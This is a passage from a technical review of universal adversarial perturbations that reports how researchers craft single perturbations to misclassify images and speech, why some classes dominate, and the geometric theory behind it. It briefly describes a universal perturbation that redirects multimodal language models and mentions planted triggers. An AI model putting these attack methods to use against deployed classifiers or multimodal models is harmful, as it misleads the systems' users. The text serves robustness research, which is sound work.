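Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, choose both the source class and the target class. One perturbation might turn "turn right" signs into "turn left" signs while leaving other signs alone. For source images, they add a second term to the loss from *CD-UAP*:

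max( max_{j≠s} fⱼ(x + v) − f_s(x + v), −D ),

where s is the target class. The term falls until s leads every other class by D and then stays constant. Without this limit, the search could keep raising the target's lead on source images and neglect its other goal, which is to leave images of the remaining classes unchanged. Those images again have a cross-entropy loss, multiplied by a weight α.

The researchers tested ten randomly chosen source and target pairs on each dataset, with an ℓ∞ budget of 15. On ImageNet, the perturbations moved about 75% of source images to the target class, along with 16% of images from the other classes. Results were best on traffic signs. For one pair, every source image moved to the target class and only 1.1% of the others did, possibly because signs of the same type look alike.

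Without the loss that protects other classes, 74.5% of the other ImageNet images and 98.7% of those in CIFAR-10 were also classified as the target class. A search that focuses on one source class and one target class therefore produces something close to an ordinary targeted universal perturbation. The next table shows the effect of α for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a smaller network on CIFAR-10.

| Weight α | ImageNet: source to target | ImageNet: others to target | CIFAR-10: source to target | CIFAR-10: others to target |
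|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 60.6% | 98.0% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 31.5% | 90.1% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 94.0% | 21.4% | 84.6% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 70.8% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 5.1% |

On ImageNet, such an attack would probably raise more suspicion than Benz and colleagues argue. At the average rates of 75% and 16%, the perturbation moves about 38 of the 50 source images to the target class, along with about 8,000 of the other 49,950 images. More than 99% of the images it moves to the target therefore come from classes the attacker meant to leave alone, and the target label appears roughly 160 times as often as usual. Even at 9%, the perturbation would move about 4,500 of these other images. Their argument is more convincing for traffic signs, where the side effects are much smaller.

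Some pairs of classes are also easier to confuse than others. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a paper on perturbations that still work after rotation or rescaling, reports that making a classifier mistake one dog breed for another is easier than making it mistake perfume for a padlock.

### What the attacker controls

The methods differ in what the attacker decides in advance and what the model's boundaries still determine.

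| Method | What the attacker sets | What remains open | Same perturbation for every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class exclusion | Boundaries the search may not step towards | Which class becomes dominant | Yes |
| Generator with diversity loss | How strongly to reward different outputs from different perturbations | The labels under each perturbation | Yes, with many to choose from |
| Chosen label distribution | How often each label appears | Which label a given input gets | No |
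| Class-discriminative perturbation | Source classes | The new labels | Yes |
| Double targeted perturbation | Source class and target class | Which other inputs also move to the target | Yes |

No universal method in the table sets the frequencies of several wrong labels at once. A perturbation that sends different source classes to different targets could come closer. Benz and colleagues first tried sending three source classes to one target on ImageNet. With three of their networks, 67% to 70% of source images reached the target on average, but so did 26% to 29% of images from other classes. Preliminary tests with several sources and several targets had only limited success.

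*Semantic Router* (2025) demonstrated a many-to-many universal perturbation for multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. This single perturbation sends inputs with different meanings to different targets. In a 2023 attempt, one perturbation also led to several targets, but only for the images used to compute it. A 2021 attempt searched for several perturbations at once, each with its own target.

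## Aiming at a chosen class, and why some classes are easier targets

A targeted universal perturbation is a single small change that moves most inputs into one class chosen by the attacker. An ordinary universal perturbation often also moves most inputs into one class, but the attacker doesn't choose which. Comparing different target classes can show whether dominant classes are unusually easy to target, and why.

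### Choosing a target and counting successes

For a target class t, the attacker looks for a vector v within the budget such that k̂(x + v) = t for most inputs x. Searches based on DeepFool need only a small change, which *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and Manab, 2023) makes for single images. The modified search always steps towards the boundary of t, however far away it is, and doesn't stop until the model predicts t. In one example, ordinary DeepFool changes the predicted label of a goose image to albatross with a perturbation of 0.23% of the largest possible ℓ2 norm, while the targeted version needs 1.57% to change it to mongoose. The targeted perturbation is larger partly because that version also requires 95% confidence in the new label.

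Attackers may choose a target class for the harm that misclassification into it causes. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) attacks apps that manage mobile networks, including one that saves power. It targets the class tied to the most conservative resource allocation, so the network keeps too much equipment running or leaves capacity unused. But the most harmful class may be hard to reach.

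The targeted fooling rate is the share of inputs that receive the label t. It is usually lower than the ordinary fooling rate, which counts every changed label. It can also depend on how many inputs come from each original class, which distorts comparisons between targets. If 60% of the inputs come from a class that is easy to push into t, then t looks like an easy target even if no inputs from other classes receive that label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a theoretical paper on adversarial examples, avoids this by giving every original class equal weight.

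### A targeted search on ImageNet

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, search for targeted universal perturbations by gradient descent. They minimise the average of this loss over batches of 32 images, for 1,000 steps:

max( max_{i≠t} fᵢ(x + v) − f_t(x + v), −κ ).

This has the same form as the target term in the double targeted loss, with κ as the limit on the target's lead.

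In their preferred version, the search treats the other classes' scores as constants when it computes the gradient, so it concentrates on raising the target's score instead of using part of the budget to lower a rival's. They report that this version generally works best, but that depends on the measure. With "sea lion" as the target, it had the highest ordinary fooling rate on four of five networks and tied for the highest on the fifth. The version without the restriction moved slightly more images into the target class, averaging 68.5% compared with 66.7%.

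The next table gives their ImageNet results with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The targeted figures are averages over eight target classes, and the last column is the standard deviation of the targeted fooling rate across them.

| Network | Untargeted search: label changed | Targeted search: label changed | Targeted search: target reached | Spread between targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.2% | 89.9% | 48.6% | 13.3 points |
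| GoogLeNet | 88.9% | 77.7% | 59.9% | 6.6 points |
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 92.5% | 75.0% | 7.8 points |
| VGG-19 | 95.0% | 91.6% | 71.6% | 6.9 points |
| ResNet-152 | 90.1% | 80.8% | 66.3% | 7.0 points |

Fixing the target class in advance lowers the ordinary fooling rate by 2 to 11 percentage points. Of the images that are fooled, only about 54% are classified as the target class on AlexNet, compared with roughly 80% on the other networks.

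Some targets are clearly harder than others. On every network, the targeted fooling rate varies by at least 6.6 points between targets, but by at most 2.5 points across five runs with the same target. The ordinary fooling rate varies by only 1.3 to 3.2 points between targets, so a hard target mostly affects which classes the fooled images are assigned to, rather than how many images are fooled. The dominant class seems to be among the easy targets. When *FG-UAP* aimed at VGG-16's dominant class, "brain coral", it fooled more images than when it aimed at any of ten random classes.

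### Evidence for a class inside the perturbation

One explanation of dominance is that the perturbation itself contains strong evidence for a class, which the network detects whatever the input underneath. In a linear classifier this is exactly true. For an input with label a,

f_t(x + v) − f_a(x + v) = [f_t(x) − f_a(x)] + (w_t − w_a)·v.

The last term is the same for every x, including x = 0, where the network's input is v alone. If the model favours t over a on that input, adding v therefore pushes every input labelled a towards t by the same amount.

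In the toy classifier with a budget of 0.61, the vector that raises B's score the most is (0.61, 0). The model labels this vector B, and adding it moves all three inputs into B. The vector that raises C's score the most is (0, 0.61). The model still labels this vector A, and adding it changes none of the inputs' labels. B's score is twice as sensitive to movement as C's. In this linear case, the feature explanation and the geometric explanation (that B's boundary is close to many inputs) describe the same numbers.

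A deep network's response to v varies from one input to the next, so a confident label for v alone might not carry over to real inputs. Vadillo and colleagues tested this on the speech model. For each class t, they looked for the perturbation that solves

maximise f_t(v), subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ 0.1,

where f_t is the model's confidence in t. The search uses no recordings at all. It starts with faint random noise and takes 100 gradient steps. They ran it 100 times for each of the 12 classes, and then added the resulting perturbations to the test recordings that the model had labelled correctly.

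| Target class | Mean fooling rate | Highest of 100 | Errors that went to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 32.57% | 37.25% | 96% |
| unknown | 30.31% | 33.88% | 95% |
| up | 25.53% | 28.19% | 93% |
| stop | 25.07% | 27.21% | 92% |
| no | 23.46% | 25.82% | 93% |
| right | 23.25% | 27.28% | 92% |
| go | 22.99% | 25.66% | 92% |
| down | 22.56% | 24.68% | 87% |
| off | 21.56% | 24.46% | 92% |
| on | 19.50% | 22.43% | 88% |
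| silence | 17.85% | 21.71% | 84% |
| yes | 16.91% | 20.40% | 83% |

Making the model confident about the perturbation alone is thus enough to fool it on many real recordings, and the model assigns nearly all of the misclassified recordings to the intended class. "Left" and "unknown" were the easiest targets. For each of the other ten classes, even the best perturbation fooled fewer recordings than the average perturbation aimed at "unknown".

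The top three classes in the ranking, "left", "unknown" and "up", also became dominant in that order in the exclusion experiment. The next two, "stop" and "no", never became dominant, although the lower-ranked "right" and "go" occasionally did.

Searches that use recordings still find more effective perturbations. The five unrestricted perturbations that favoured "left" most strongly had an average fooling rate of 41.8%, and the seven that led to "up" with both classes excluded averaged 34.3%. The perturbations found without recordings reached about three quarters of those rates. Part of a universal perturbation's effectiveness must therefore depend on how it combines with real speech.

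The results for individual classes suggest that "left" has a high average fooling rate because it works on nearly all classes, although several other targets do better on particular ones. Aiming at "left" fooled the model on between 21% and 48% of the recordings in every other class except "silence", where the rate was 14%. It fooled the model on 43% of "yes" recordings, while no other target exceeded 18%. Aiming at "no" fooled the model on 72% of "go" recordings but only 7% of "stop" recordings, and aiming at "go" fooled it on 69% of "no" recordings but only 9% of "stop" recordings. "No" and "go" rhyme, so each is an easy target for recordings of the other, but both work poorly on several other classes.

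### Correlations during the ordinary search

Vadillo and colleagues also followed their ten unrestricted searches step by step. They measured the fooling rate, the share of recordings pushed into the dominant class, and the model's confidence that the perturbation alone belonged to that class. The average correlations during the first pass were

- 0.79 between the fooling rate and the confidence,
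- 0.87 between the fooling rate and the share in the dominant class, and
- 0.91 between that share and the confidence.

High correlations are unsurprising because the search keeps only steps that raise the fooling rate. Any quantity that rises over the same few hundred steps will correlate with the fooling rate, even if neither affects the other. The fooling rate also includes most of the recordings that move to the dominant class, so those two measures overlap. And when a perturbation had two dominant classes, Vadillo and colleagues used the one that the model assigned to the perturbation itself, so some of the agreement in the results comes from that choice.

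Correlating the step-to-step changes would be more informative. If the confidence jumps at the same steps as the fooling rate, their shared upward trend cannot explain the match. They do not report this test.

### Image, perturbation and sum

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in image networks by comparing complete lists of scores. An ImageNet network produces 1,000 scores for an image, another 1,000 for the perturbation alone, and a third set for their sum. The Pearson correlation between two lists is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the scores in one list rise in exact proportion to those in the other, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. They treated the input whose scores correlated more strongly with those of the sum as having more influence on the output.

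To check this measure, they added the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs and ran VGG-19 on the sums. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, the matching photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

They then replaced one of the photographs with noise or a perturbation:

- With moderate random noise, the scores for the photograph and the sum had a correlation of 0.91, so the photograph still determined the output.
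- With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the sum's scores correlated strongly with the perturbation's and hardly at all with the photograph's.
- With an untargeted universal perturbation, the perturbation again had more influence than the photograph, but its lead was smaller.
- With a perturbation made for that one photograph, the photograph had more influence, although the network misclassified the sum. The perturbation alone looked like noise to the network.

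Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features and that images act like noise added to them. If so, the content of the images used in the search should matter little. They tested this with photographs from three other collections. The average targeted fooling rate over the five networks was between 60.6% and 63.3%, close to the 64.3% they obtained with ImageNet photographs. But plain white images and random noise gave worse results. Images therefore resemble noise only loosely, since the search apparently needs their natural structure to produce a perturbation that can override it.

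*Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack*, from the same research group, applies this idea to the dominant label, which it calls the "pseudo-target". When VGG-16 received only the perturbation, its highest-scoring classes were almost the same, in almost the same order, as the classes with the highest average scores for perturbed images. The paper also compares activity inside the network for 100 random images. The activity for a perturbed image resembles that for the original image in the first few layers, but resembles that for the perturbation in the deeper layers.

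Ye and colleagues observed the same shift across the layers of VGG-19 on all 10,000 test images. They designed each perturbation v so that the network's output for x + v would match its output for v alone, which is close to a direct test of the feature explanation. The networks assigned the perturbations alone to their dominant classes with 94% to 100% confidence, and assigned 74% to 93% of the perturbed images to the same classes.

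The two papers disagree about whether it helps to aim for such dominance directly. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* compared nearly the same objective as Ye and colleagues used with one that only pushes the output away from the original image's. The dominance objective had the lower fooling rate, 94.6% against 97.4% on VGG-16 and 80.2% against 90.2% on ResNet-152. The paper infers that dominance arises naturally from the optimisation and that aiming for it does not help. However, Ye and colleagues reached 97.4% and 94.2% on the same two architectures. Their search took about 12,500 steps, while the other paper describes searches of 1,000, so its weaker results may come from stopping early and are not good evidence against the feature explanation.

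### What kind of feature it is

The evidence so far shows how the network responds to a perturbation, but not whether the perturbation contains anything that real members of the class have in common. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues) studied this question using targeted perturbations for a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad groups, such as birds, cars and fungi.

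When magnified, the universal perturbations made by Park and colleagues showed shapes that people could recognise, including bird heads and outlines of cars. Standard perturbations, each made for one image, did not. The researchers also cut random patches out of the universal perturbations and tested each one separately. The patches that most often produced the target label were also the most recognisable.

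Position also mattered less for universal perturbations. After a shift of more than eight pixels, standard perturbations reached the target class no more often than chance, while universal ones kept part of their effect. This helps explain how the five perturbations for GoogLeNet could look alike but be almost perpendicular. Moving a pattern changes which pixels it occupies, so its inner product with the original can be close to zero even though the network still detects the same thing. Park and colleagues therefore doubt that small inner products show that perturbations are diverse.

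They then measured how much the perturbations reveal about real images. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the correct label in ordinary data but that a small perturbation can alter enough to mislead the model. Park and colleagues used a test devised by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019:

1. Choose a random target class for each training image.
2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing network predict that class.
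3. Label the altered image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog may carry the label "bird".
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

The original content of the images has no connection with the new labels, so the new network can learn only from what the perturbations add. If it does better than the 10% expected by chance, the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real members of the classes. The new network's accuracy was 74.5% with standard perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones. So although universal perturbations look more like the target class to people, a network learns much less about the class from them.

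Even 23.2% could overstate the contribution of non-robust features, because a small perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature, such as a visible shape. To check this, Park and colleagues replaced the random targets with a fixed cycle, in which every image of one class gets the label of the next, so the robust features in the original image point to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 19.1%, compared with 26.5% for random targets under the same ℓ∞ budget, so robust features cannot account for all of the signal. In another test, as they amplified a universal perturbation, an ordinary network predicted the target class more and more often, but a network trained to resist perturbations did not.

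The signal weakens quickly as a perturbation has to work on more images.

| Images used to compute each perturbation | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

A perturbation that has to work on several images seems to contain different patterns from a single-image perturbation, not just weaker ones. If two images were only splitting one budget, perturbations for pairs should give about the same accuracy as single-image perturbations with half the budget. The accuracy was 57.1% for pairs, far below the 76.6% for single images at half budget.

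In the journal version of their paper, Vadillo and colleagues propose that dominance in the speech model is connected with the model's sensitivity to patterns in the data that it recognises as a class with high confidence. Park and colleagues' results support the idea that the model reacts to class-related patterns, but they also suggest that these patterns are a small and unrepresentative part of what identifies real members of the class. The comparison is indirect, since Park and colleagues studied images and did not compare dominant classes with others.

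### Cause or by-product

The network's confidence when it classifies v alone measures how v affects one more input, an all-zero recording. That confidence cannot cause errors during an attack, because the network never classifies v alone then. A perturbation that moves most recordings into "left" might well move an empty recording there too, which would explain the high correlations.

The per-class speech test is stronger evidence than the correlations, because Vadillo and colleagues deliberately raised the confidence and the errors rose too. But each step changed the perturbation, which affects both the confidence and the errors. The test therefore shows that the two are closely linked in this network, but not which property of the network links them.

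Sensitivity also needs explaining. If a class counts as "sensitive" because perturbations aimed at it fool many inputs, then saying that sensitive classes become dominant nearly repeats the observation. A real explanation would predict the dominant class from something measured without perturbations. One candidate is how well the model recognises each class, since a poorly learned class might have unreliable boundaries. "Unknown" fits this idea because it has the lowest accuracy, but "left" has above-average accuracy. Across the 12 classes, the correlation between a class's accuracy and the fooling rate of perturbations aimed at it is −0.40, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about a fifth of the time.

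*FG-UAP* proposes another possible explanation, called neural collapse. Late in training, the network's final internal features for images of the same class move closer to their average. The last layer then receives nearly identical inputs for images that look different to people, which would help one perturbation work on all of them. However, complete collapse arranges the classes symmetrically, so it doesn't explain why "brain coral" dominates instead of another class. Any preference would have to come from incomplete collapse or from earlier layers.

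The dominant label can change when the search for a perturbation uses images from a different class, so a network's classes have no fixed ranking of sensitivity. An explanation of why some classes are easier targets therefore has to include the input images as well as the target class.

Three experiments on the speech model could help separate cause from by-product.

The first would repeat the ordinary search with a penalty on the model's confidence that v alone belongs to "left". If the new perturbations still sent most recordings to "left", the label the model gives v alone would be a by-product. If the fooling rate fell sharply, that would suggest both effects depend on the same property of the network.

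The second would change the model but not the search. Researchers could train the network to label faint sounds without speech as "silence", while changing its answers on normal recordings as little as possible. If "left" remained dominant, the model's response to isolated perturbations would not explain why.

The third would change the training data by adding a faint, consistent sound to the recordings of "yes", the hardest target. This should make the model more sensitive to "yes". If the feature explanation is right, "yes" would then become a much easier target and perhaps a dominant class. A trigger planted in a model is an extreme version of this change.

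The third experiment would require training several networks from different random starting points, some with the added sound and some without. If "left" dominated in all the networks trained without the sound, the cause would probably be the recordings or the architecture, but if the dominant class varied, the cause would largely be random variation in training. The existing results come from a single network and fit either explanation.

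## The geometry behind dominant classes

Perturbations aimed at a chosen class show that "left" and "unknown" are easy targets for the speech model, but they don't explain why. Researchers have looked for the reason in the size of the decision regions and in the orientation and curvature of their boundaries.

### Do dominant classes have larger regions?

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conjectured that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them good candidates for fooling most images. Vadillo and colleagues tested this idea on the speech model with 1,000,000 random inputs, drawing each input's 16,000 values uniformly between −1 and 1. The model labelled every input "silence", which was never a dominant class.

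If "left" filled even three millionths of the input space, a sample of this size would have had a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The most common dominant class therefore takes up almost none of the input space, and the conjecture fails for this model if "large" means a large share of that space.

However, the test provides little evidence about the space around real recordings. A uniformly random input is loud static with an ℓ2 norm of about 73, and is at least about that far from any recording. A universal perturbation moves a recording by at most 0.1. All one million samples were therefore hundreds of times further from any recording than a perturbation can move it.

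Suppose a new class D in the toy classifier covers everything to the right of x1 = 0.8. Class B shrinks to a strip 0.3 wide and fills a negligible share of the plane, but v = (0.61, 0) still moves all three inputs into it because the strip is next to them.

A better version of the conjecture would concern only the space within the perturbation budget. One could test it by adding random noise of the permitted size to real recordings and counting the wrong labels. But even local volume may be the wrong quantity, because random vectors fool a network far less often than a universal perturbation of the same norm. A universal perturbation is therefore very untypical of the perturbations the budget allows.

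### Boundaries that face the same way

A random vector of length R in d dimensions has a component of only about R/√d along any given direction, so it needs a length of about √d·‖r‖ to cross a flat boundary at distance ‖r‖. This gives the estimate of 20,000 for a typical ImageNet image. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about that long. The actual perturbations are a tenth as long, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred that the directions are related.

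To measure this, they computed the shortest step r(x) to the boundary for many images. Each step is normal to the boundary where it ends. They scaled the steps to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖₂ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖₂ ].

A singular value decomposition of N finds perpendicular directions, called singular vectors, and orders them by their singular values. The square of each singular value is the sum of the squared lengths of the columns' projections onto that direction. If a few singular values are large and the rest are small, most of the normals lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

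In the toy classifier, B has the nearest boundary for all three inputs, so every column is (1, 0) and the singular values are √3 and 0. The fourth input from the earlier example, at (−0.4, 0.4), is closest to C and adds the column (0, 1). The singular values become √3 and 1. The leading direction still points towards B, the nearest class for most inputs. Shared normals could produce a dominant class in this way.

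For CaffeNet, the singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix with random columns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then picked a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used in the decomposition, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

A rough calculation, not in their paper, gives a similar figure. CaffeNet's inputs have about 150,000 values, so the estimate of 20,000 implies that a typical image is about 50 away from its nearest boundary. A random vector of norm 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace has a component of about 200 along any direction in it. If every normal lay in the subspace, the vector would cross the nearest boundary for about 40% of the images. The match is partly luck, because the normals lie only partly in the subspace and each image has more than one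 boundary nearby. But the calculation shows that a random vector is limited because it points away from the nearest boundary for half of the images, whereas the universal search can choose a direction that works for most of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the argument into a theorem. Suppose that every input is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, that the boundaries are locally flat, and that an m-dimensional subspace contains at least a share 1 − η of the length of every normal. Then there is a vector v with

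‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e·m) / (δ(1 − η)), where e ≈ 2.718,

such that v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs. The proof picks v at random from the subspace. For each input, v has a large enough component along the normal with probability at least 1 − δ. The average fooling rate over all choices of v is therefore at least 1 − δ, and some v must do at least as well as the average.

The boundary normals of a linear classifier with K classes are differences between its K weight vectors, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. With 12 classes and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 27 times the distance to the nearest boundary. Random noise in the 16,000-dimensional speech space would need about 126 times that distance.

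The theorem has two weaknesses as an explanation for deep networks. The subspace that captures the normals to their decision boundaries typically has more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound large. The theorem also allows a vector to be added to some inputs and subtracted from others, while an attacker has to add the same vector to every input. If two classes are equally common and the boundary between them is flat, a single vector can fool at most half of the inputs.

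The low-dimensional pattern also depends on how a network was trained. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the analysis on the MNIST handwritten digits, using perturbations made with a single gradient step. A random vector from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled an ordinary network on 36% of the digits. For a network with adversarial training, on both perturbed and clean images, the singular values fell more slowly and the fooling rate was only 1.7%. That low rate is weak evidence that the shared directions disappeared, because adversarial training makes a network resist perturbations of this size in general.

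### Shared directions in the speech model

Vadillo and colleagues ran the same analysis at three stages of the speech model's processing: the raw waveform, the spectrogram (the strength of each frequency in each frame) and the final table of 99 × 40 features. They computed a DeepFool perturbation for each recording's waveform and measured how much it changed the spectrogram and the features.

In the raw waveform, the singular values fell slowly and almost linearly, as they did for random noise, so no small set of directions captured the perturbations. In the spectrogram and the features, the values fell roughly exponentially, and fewer than about 150 directions captured most of the change in the 3,960 features.

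The difference is probably due to a property of sound waves. Shifting a pure tone by a quarter of a cycle produces a waveform perpendicular to the original, with the same frequency and strength. Two perturbations can therefore have nearly the same effect on the features even when they are almost perpendicular as vectors of 16,000 numbers.

But the universal perturbations for this model are waveforms, and they work even though the normals show no common pattern in waveform space. Their larger budget, an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, helps to explain how. In the researchers' separate experiments on label distributions, perturbations tailored to each recording fooled the model about 63% of the time with a norm of only 0.01. If the boundary is flat and 0.01 away, a perturbation of norm 0.1 can cross it at an angle of up to 84 degrees from the normal. The normals therefore need only a slight tendency in common,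 which could easily be invisible in a plot of singular values.

The fast decay of the singular values in the features does not by itself show that the boundaries are related. When Vadillo and colleagues added random noise to the waveforms and measured the resulting changes in the features, the singular values also fell exponentially. The decline was slow and linear only when they generated the noise directly as a table of features. Much of the pattern must therefore come from the conversion of sound into features, before the neural network is involved.

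Vadillo and colleagues drew random vectors from the span of the first N singular vectors, scaled them to a norm of 100, and added them to the features. That norm is about the median size of the change that their ten universal perturbations cause. With N up to 100, vectors based on the DeepFool perturbations fooled the model on about 48% of recordings, compared with about 17% for vectors based on random noise. With N = 500, the DeepFool rate fell to about 18%.

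Dilution can explain this drop. If the 50 leading directions have most of the effect, a random vector of norm 100 in a 100-dimensional span has a component of length about 71 along them. In a 500-dimensional span, that component has length only about 32, and most of the vector lies in directions with little effect.

To connect the directions with dominant classes, the researchers added the singular vectors to the features one at a time and recorded the wrong labels that resulted. The table covers the first 50 vectors, which had the highest fooling rates.

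| Source of the singular vectors | Vectors that sent more than half of their errors to "left" or "unknown" | Vectors with a stronger concentration |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool perturbations | 84% | 62% sent more than 80% there |
| Random noise | 32% | 2% sent more than 70% there |

If errors were spread evenly over the 11 wrong classes, the two dominant classes would receive 18% of them. The directions that point towards nearby boundaries lead mostly to these two classes, which is the best geometric evidence about dominance in the speech model. Random noise also favours them to some extent, which is consistent with the idea that they fill more of the space close to real recordings.

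An attacker can change the waveform but not the features directly, and because the frames overlap, many tables of features do not correspond to any recording. The 48% is therefore not the success rate of a usable attack. DeepFool pushes each recording to its nearest boundary, so its perturbations will point towards "left" and "unknown" if those are often the nearest classes. The result does not explain why they are so close to so many recordings.

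### How a curved boundary helps

A sideways step from an input can reach a boundary that bends around it. Suppose an input is at (0, 0) and the nearest boundary point is (0, 1). If the boundary is the flat line x2 = 1, a step to the left or right never reaches it. If the boundary is the curve x2 = 1 − 0.25·x1², a step of 2 in either direction reaches it. If the boundary is x2 = 1 + 0.25·x1², which bends away from the input, no sideways step reaches it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the boundary positively curved when it bends around the input and negatively curved when it bends away.

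Their second theorem in the 2017 paper replaces the flat boundary with a quadratic one. Let r be the shortest step from an input to its boundary, again with length 1. At the point where r ends, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the gap between the two tied scores, and α is the length of the gap's gradient. The theorem assumes the following:

- Any vector v of length at most ρ changes the label if (1/α)(v − r)ᵀH(v − r) + rᵀ(v − r) ≥ 0.
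- There is an m-dimensional subspace S in which most directions are positively curved for almost every input. More exactly, for a random unit vector from S, the inequality (1/α)uᵀHu ≥ κ‖u‖² holds for every u in the plane of that vector and r, with probability at least 1 − β.

The constant κ measures how strongly the boundary bends. (The paper's definition has the first inequality the other way round, but the proof uses the form given here.) If both assumptions hold for

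ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ,

then some vector of length at most ρ changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the inputs.

The proof again starts with a random vector. Write v = ρs, where s is a random unit vector from S. When the curvature assumption holds, the expression in the first assumption is at least

κρ² + κ − 1 + (1 − 2κ)ρ(s·r).

In a subspace with many dimensions, s is nearly perpendicular to r for most inputs, so the last term is small. The rest becomes positive once ρ reaches about 1/√κ, which is the second part of the formula for ρ. The first part is a safety margin for cases where s points away from the boundary. As in the flat case, some vector must do at least as well as the average vector.

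With m = 50, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the curved theorem's bound is 6.6 times the distance to the nearest boundary. The flat theorem gives about 117 times that distance for the same m and δ, even if the subspace contains all the normals. The curved theorem also applies to a single vector with a fixed sign. Curvature can therefore explain how a universal perturbation fools far more than half of the inputs while staying small.

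Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the second assumption on LeNet, a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. They averaged the second-derivative matrices at boundary points near 100 training images and took the directions with the largest positive curvature. Near 1,000 new images, the boundary still curved positively on average along random combinations of these directions, as long as the researchers used only a few of the directions.

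Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, although they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. The rate was comparable to that of the 2016 search, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of shared normals fooled the network less often. The researchers also found that the boundary curved strongly around the images in the directions of perturbations from the 2016 search, but was almost flat in random directions.

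*Classification regions of deep neural networks* reports that decision boundaries are almost flat in most directions and that negative curvature outweighs positive in the rest. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* also reports negative average curvature near images in ordinarily trained networks. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which requires only a few positively curved directions that many inputs share.

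The curvature measurements are also open to doubt. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, and their boundaries consist of flat pieces. The curvature is therefore zero or undefined everywhere, so researchers estimate it from differences in the gradient over short distances. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* avoids this problem by training networks with a smooth function instead. It also points out that earlier papers used several curvature formulas without deriving them. The formula in the 2017 paper does not divide by the length of the gradient, which affects the size of the curvature at a point but not its sign.

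The theorem concerns only whether the label changes, so a perturbation that sent each input to a different wrong class would satisfy it too. An explanation of dominant classes must also link the curved directions to particular classes.

### Curved directions and class identity

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found a link between dominant classes and the geometry of the network's decision boundaries. For each class c, they took images that the network assigned to other classes and used DeepFool to move each one to its boundary with c. They then averaged the second-derivative matrices at those boundary points and used the average to find the most strongly curved directions for that class.

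The effect of moving along a direction depended on its curvature:

- Along the most positively curved directions, more and more images moved into class c as the step grew.
- Along the most negatively curved directions, images of class c moved out of it.
- Flat directions had almost no effect on any class's score over a wide range of step lengths.

One positively curved direction for "frog" looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes. Adding these stripes to an image of a deer makes a CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog, and they have a similar effect on other images.

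Some connection with class c is built in, because the method starts from boundaries with that class. The more surprising finding is how little the effect depends on the image. When Jetley and colleagues plotted the class score against the step length, the curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. This means that the score is approximately a sum of two parts,

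f_c(x) ≈ G(component of x along the direction) + H(everything else in x),

where H is now a function and not a matrix. Adding a vector along the direction changes only the first part. If a large enough step raises G above whatever the other classes can gain, it sends nearly all images to c, whatever they show.

The curves were also roughly symmetric, so subtracting the stripes had a similar effect to adding them. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a contrast because natural images contain both signs. For example, a black bird and a white bird contrast with a blue sky in opposite ways, but both are birds. The simple curve above would also produce symmetry, since a step of 2 to the left or right crosses it.

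The network uses these directions to classify images, so they are not mere defects. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the images' components along the most curved directions, a fairly small number of directions was in many cases enough for most of the network's normal accuracy. The flattest directions contributed far less. DeepFool perturbations, single-step attacks and universal perturbations all had most of their length in the directions that the network needed for classification.

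Jetley and colleagues conclude that this explains the dominant labels reported in 2016, because particular directions lead to particular classes. Their account explains why a universal perturbation sends many images to the same class, but not which class, since they found similar directions for every class they examined. One natural extension is that the dominant class has the most strongly curved shared directions, so the shortest perturbation can reach it. Vadillo and colleagues name curvature as a subject for future work but have no measurements that would test this for "left".

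### Shortcuts that DeepFool might miss

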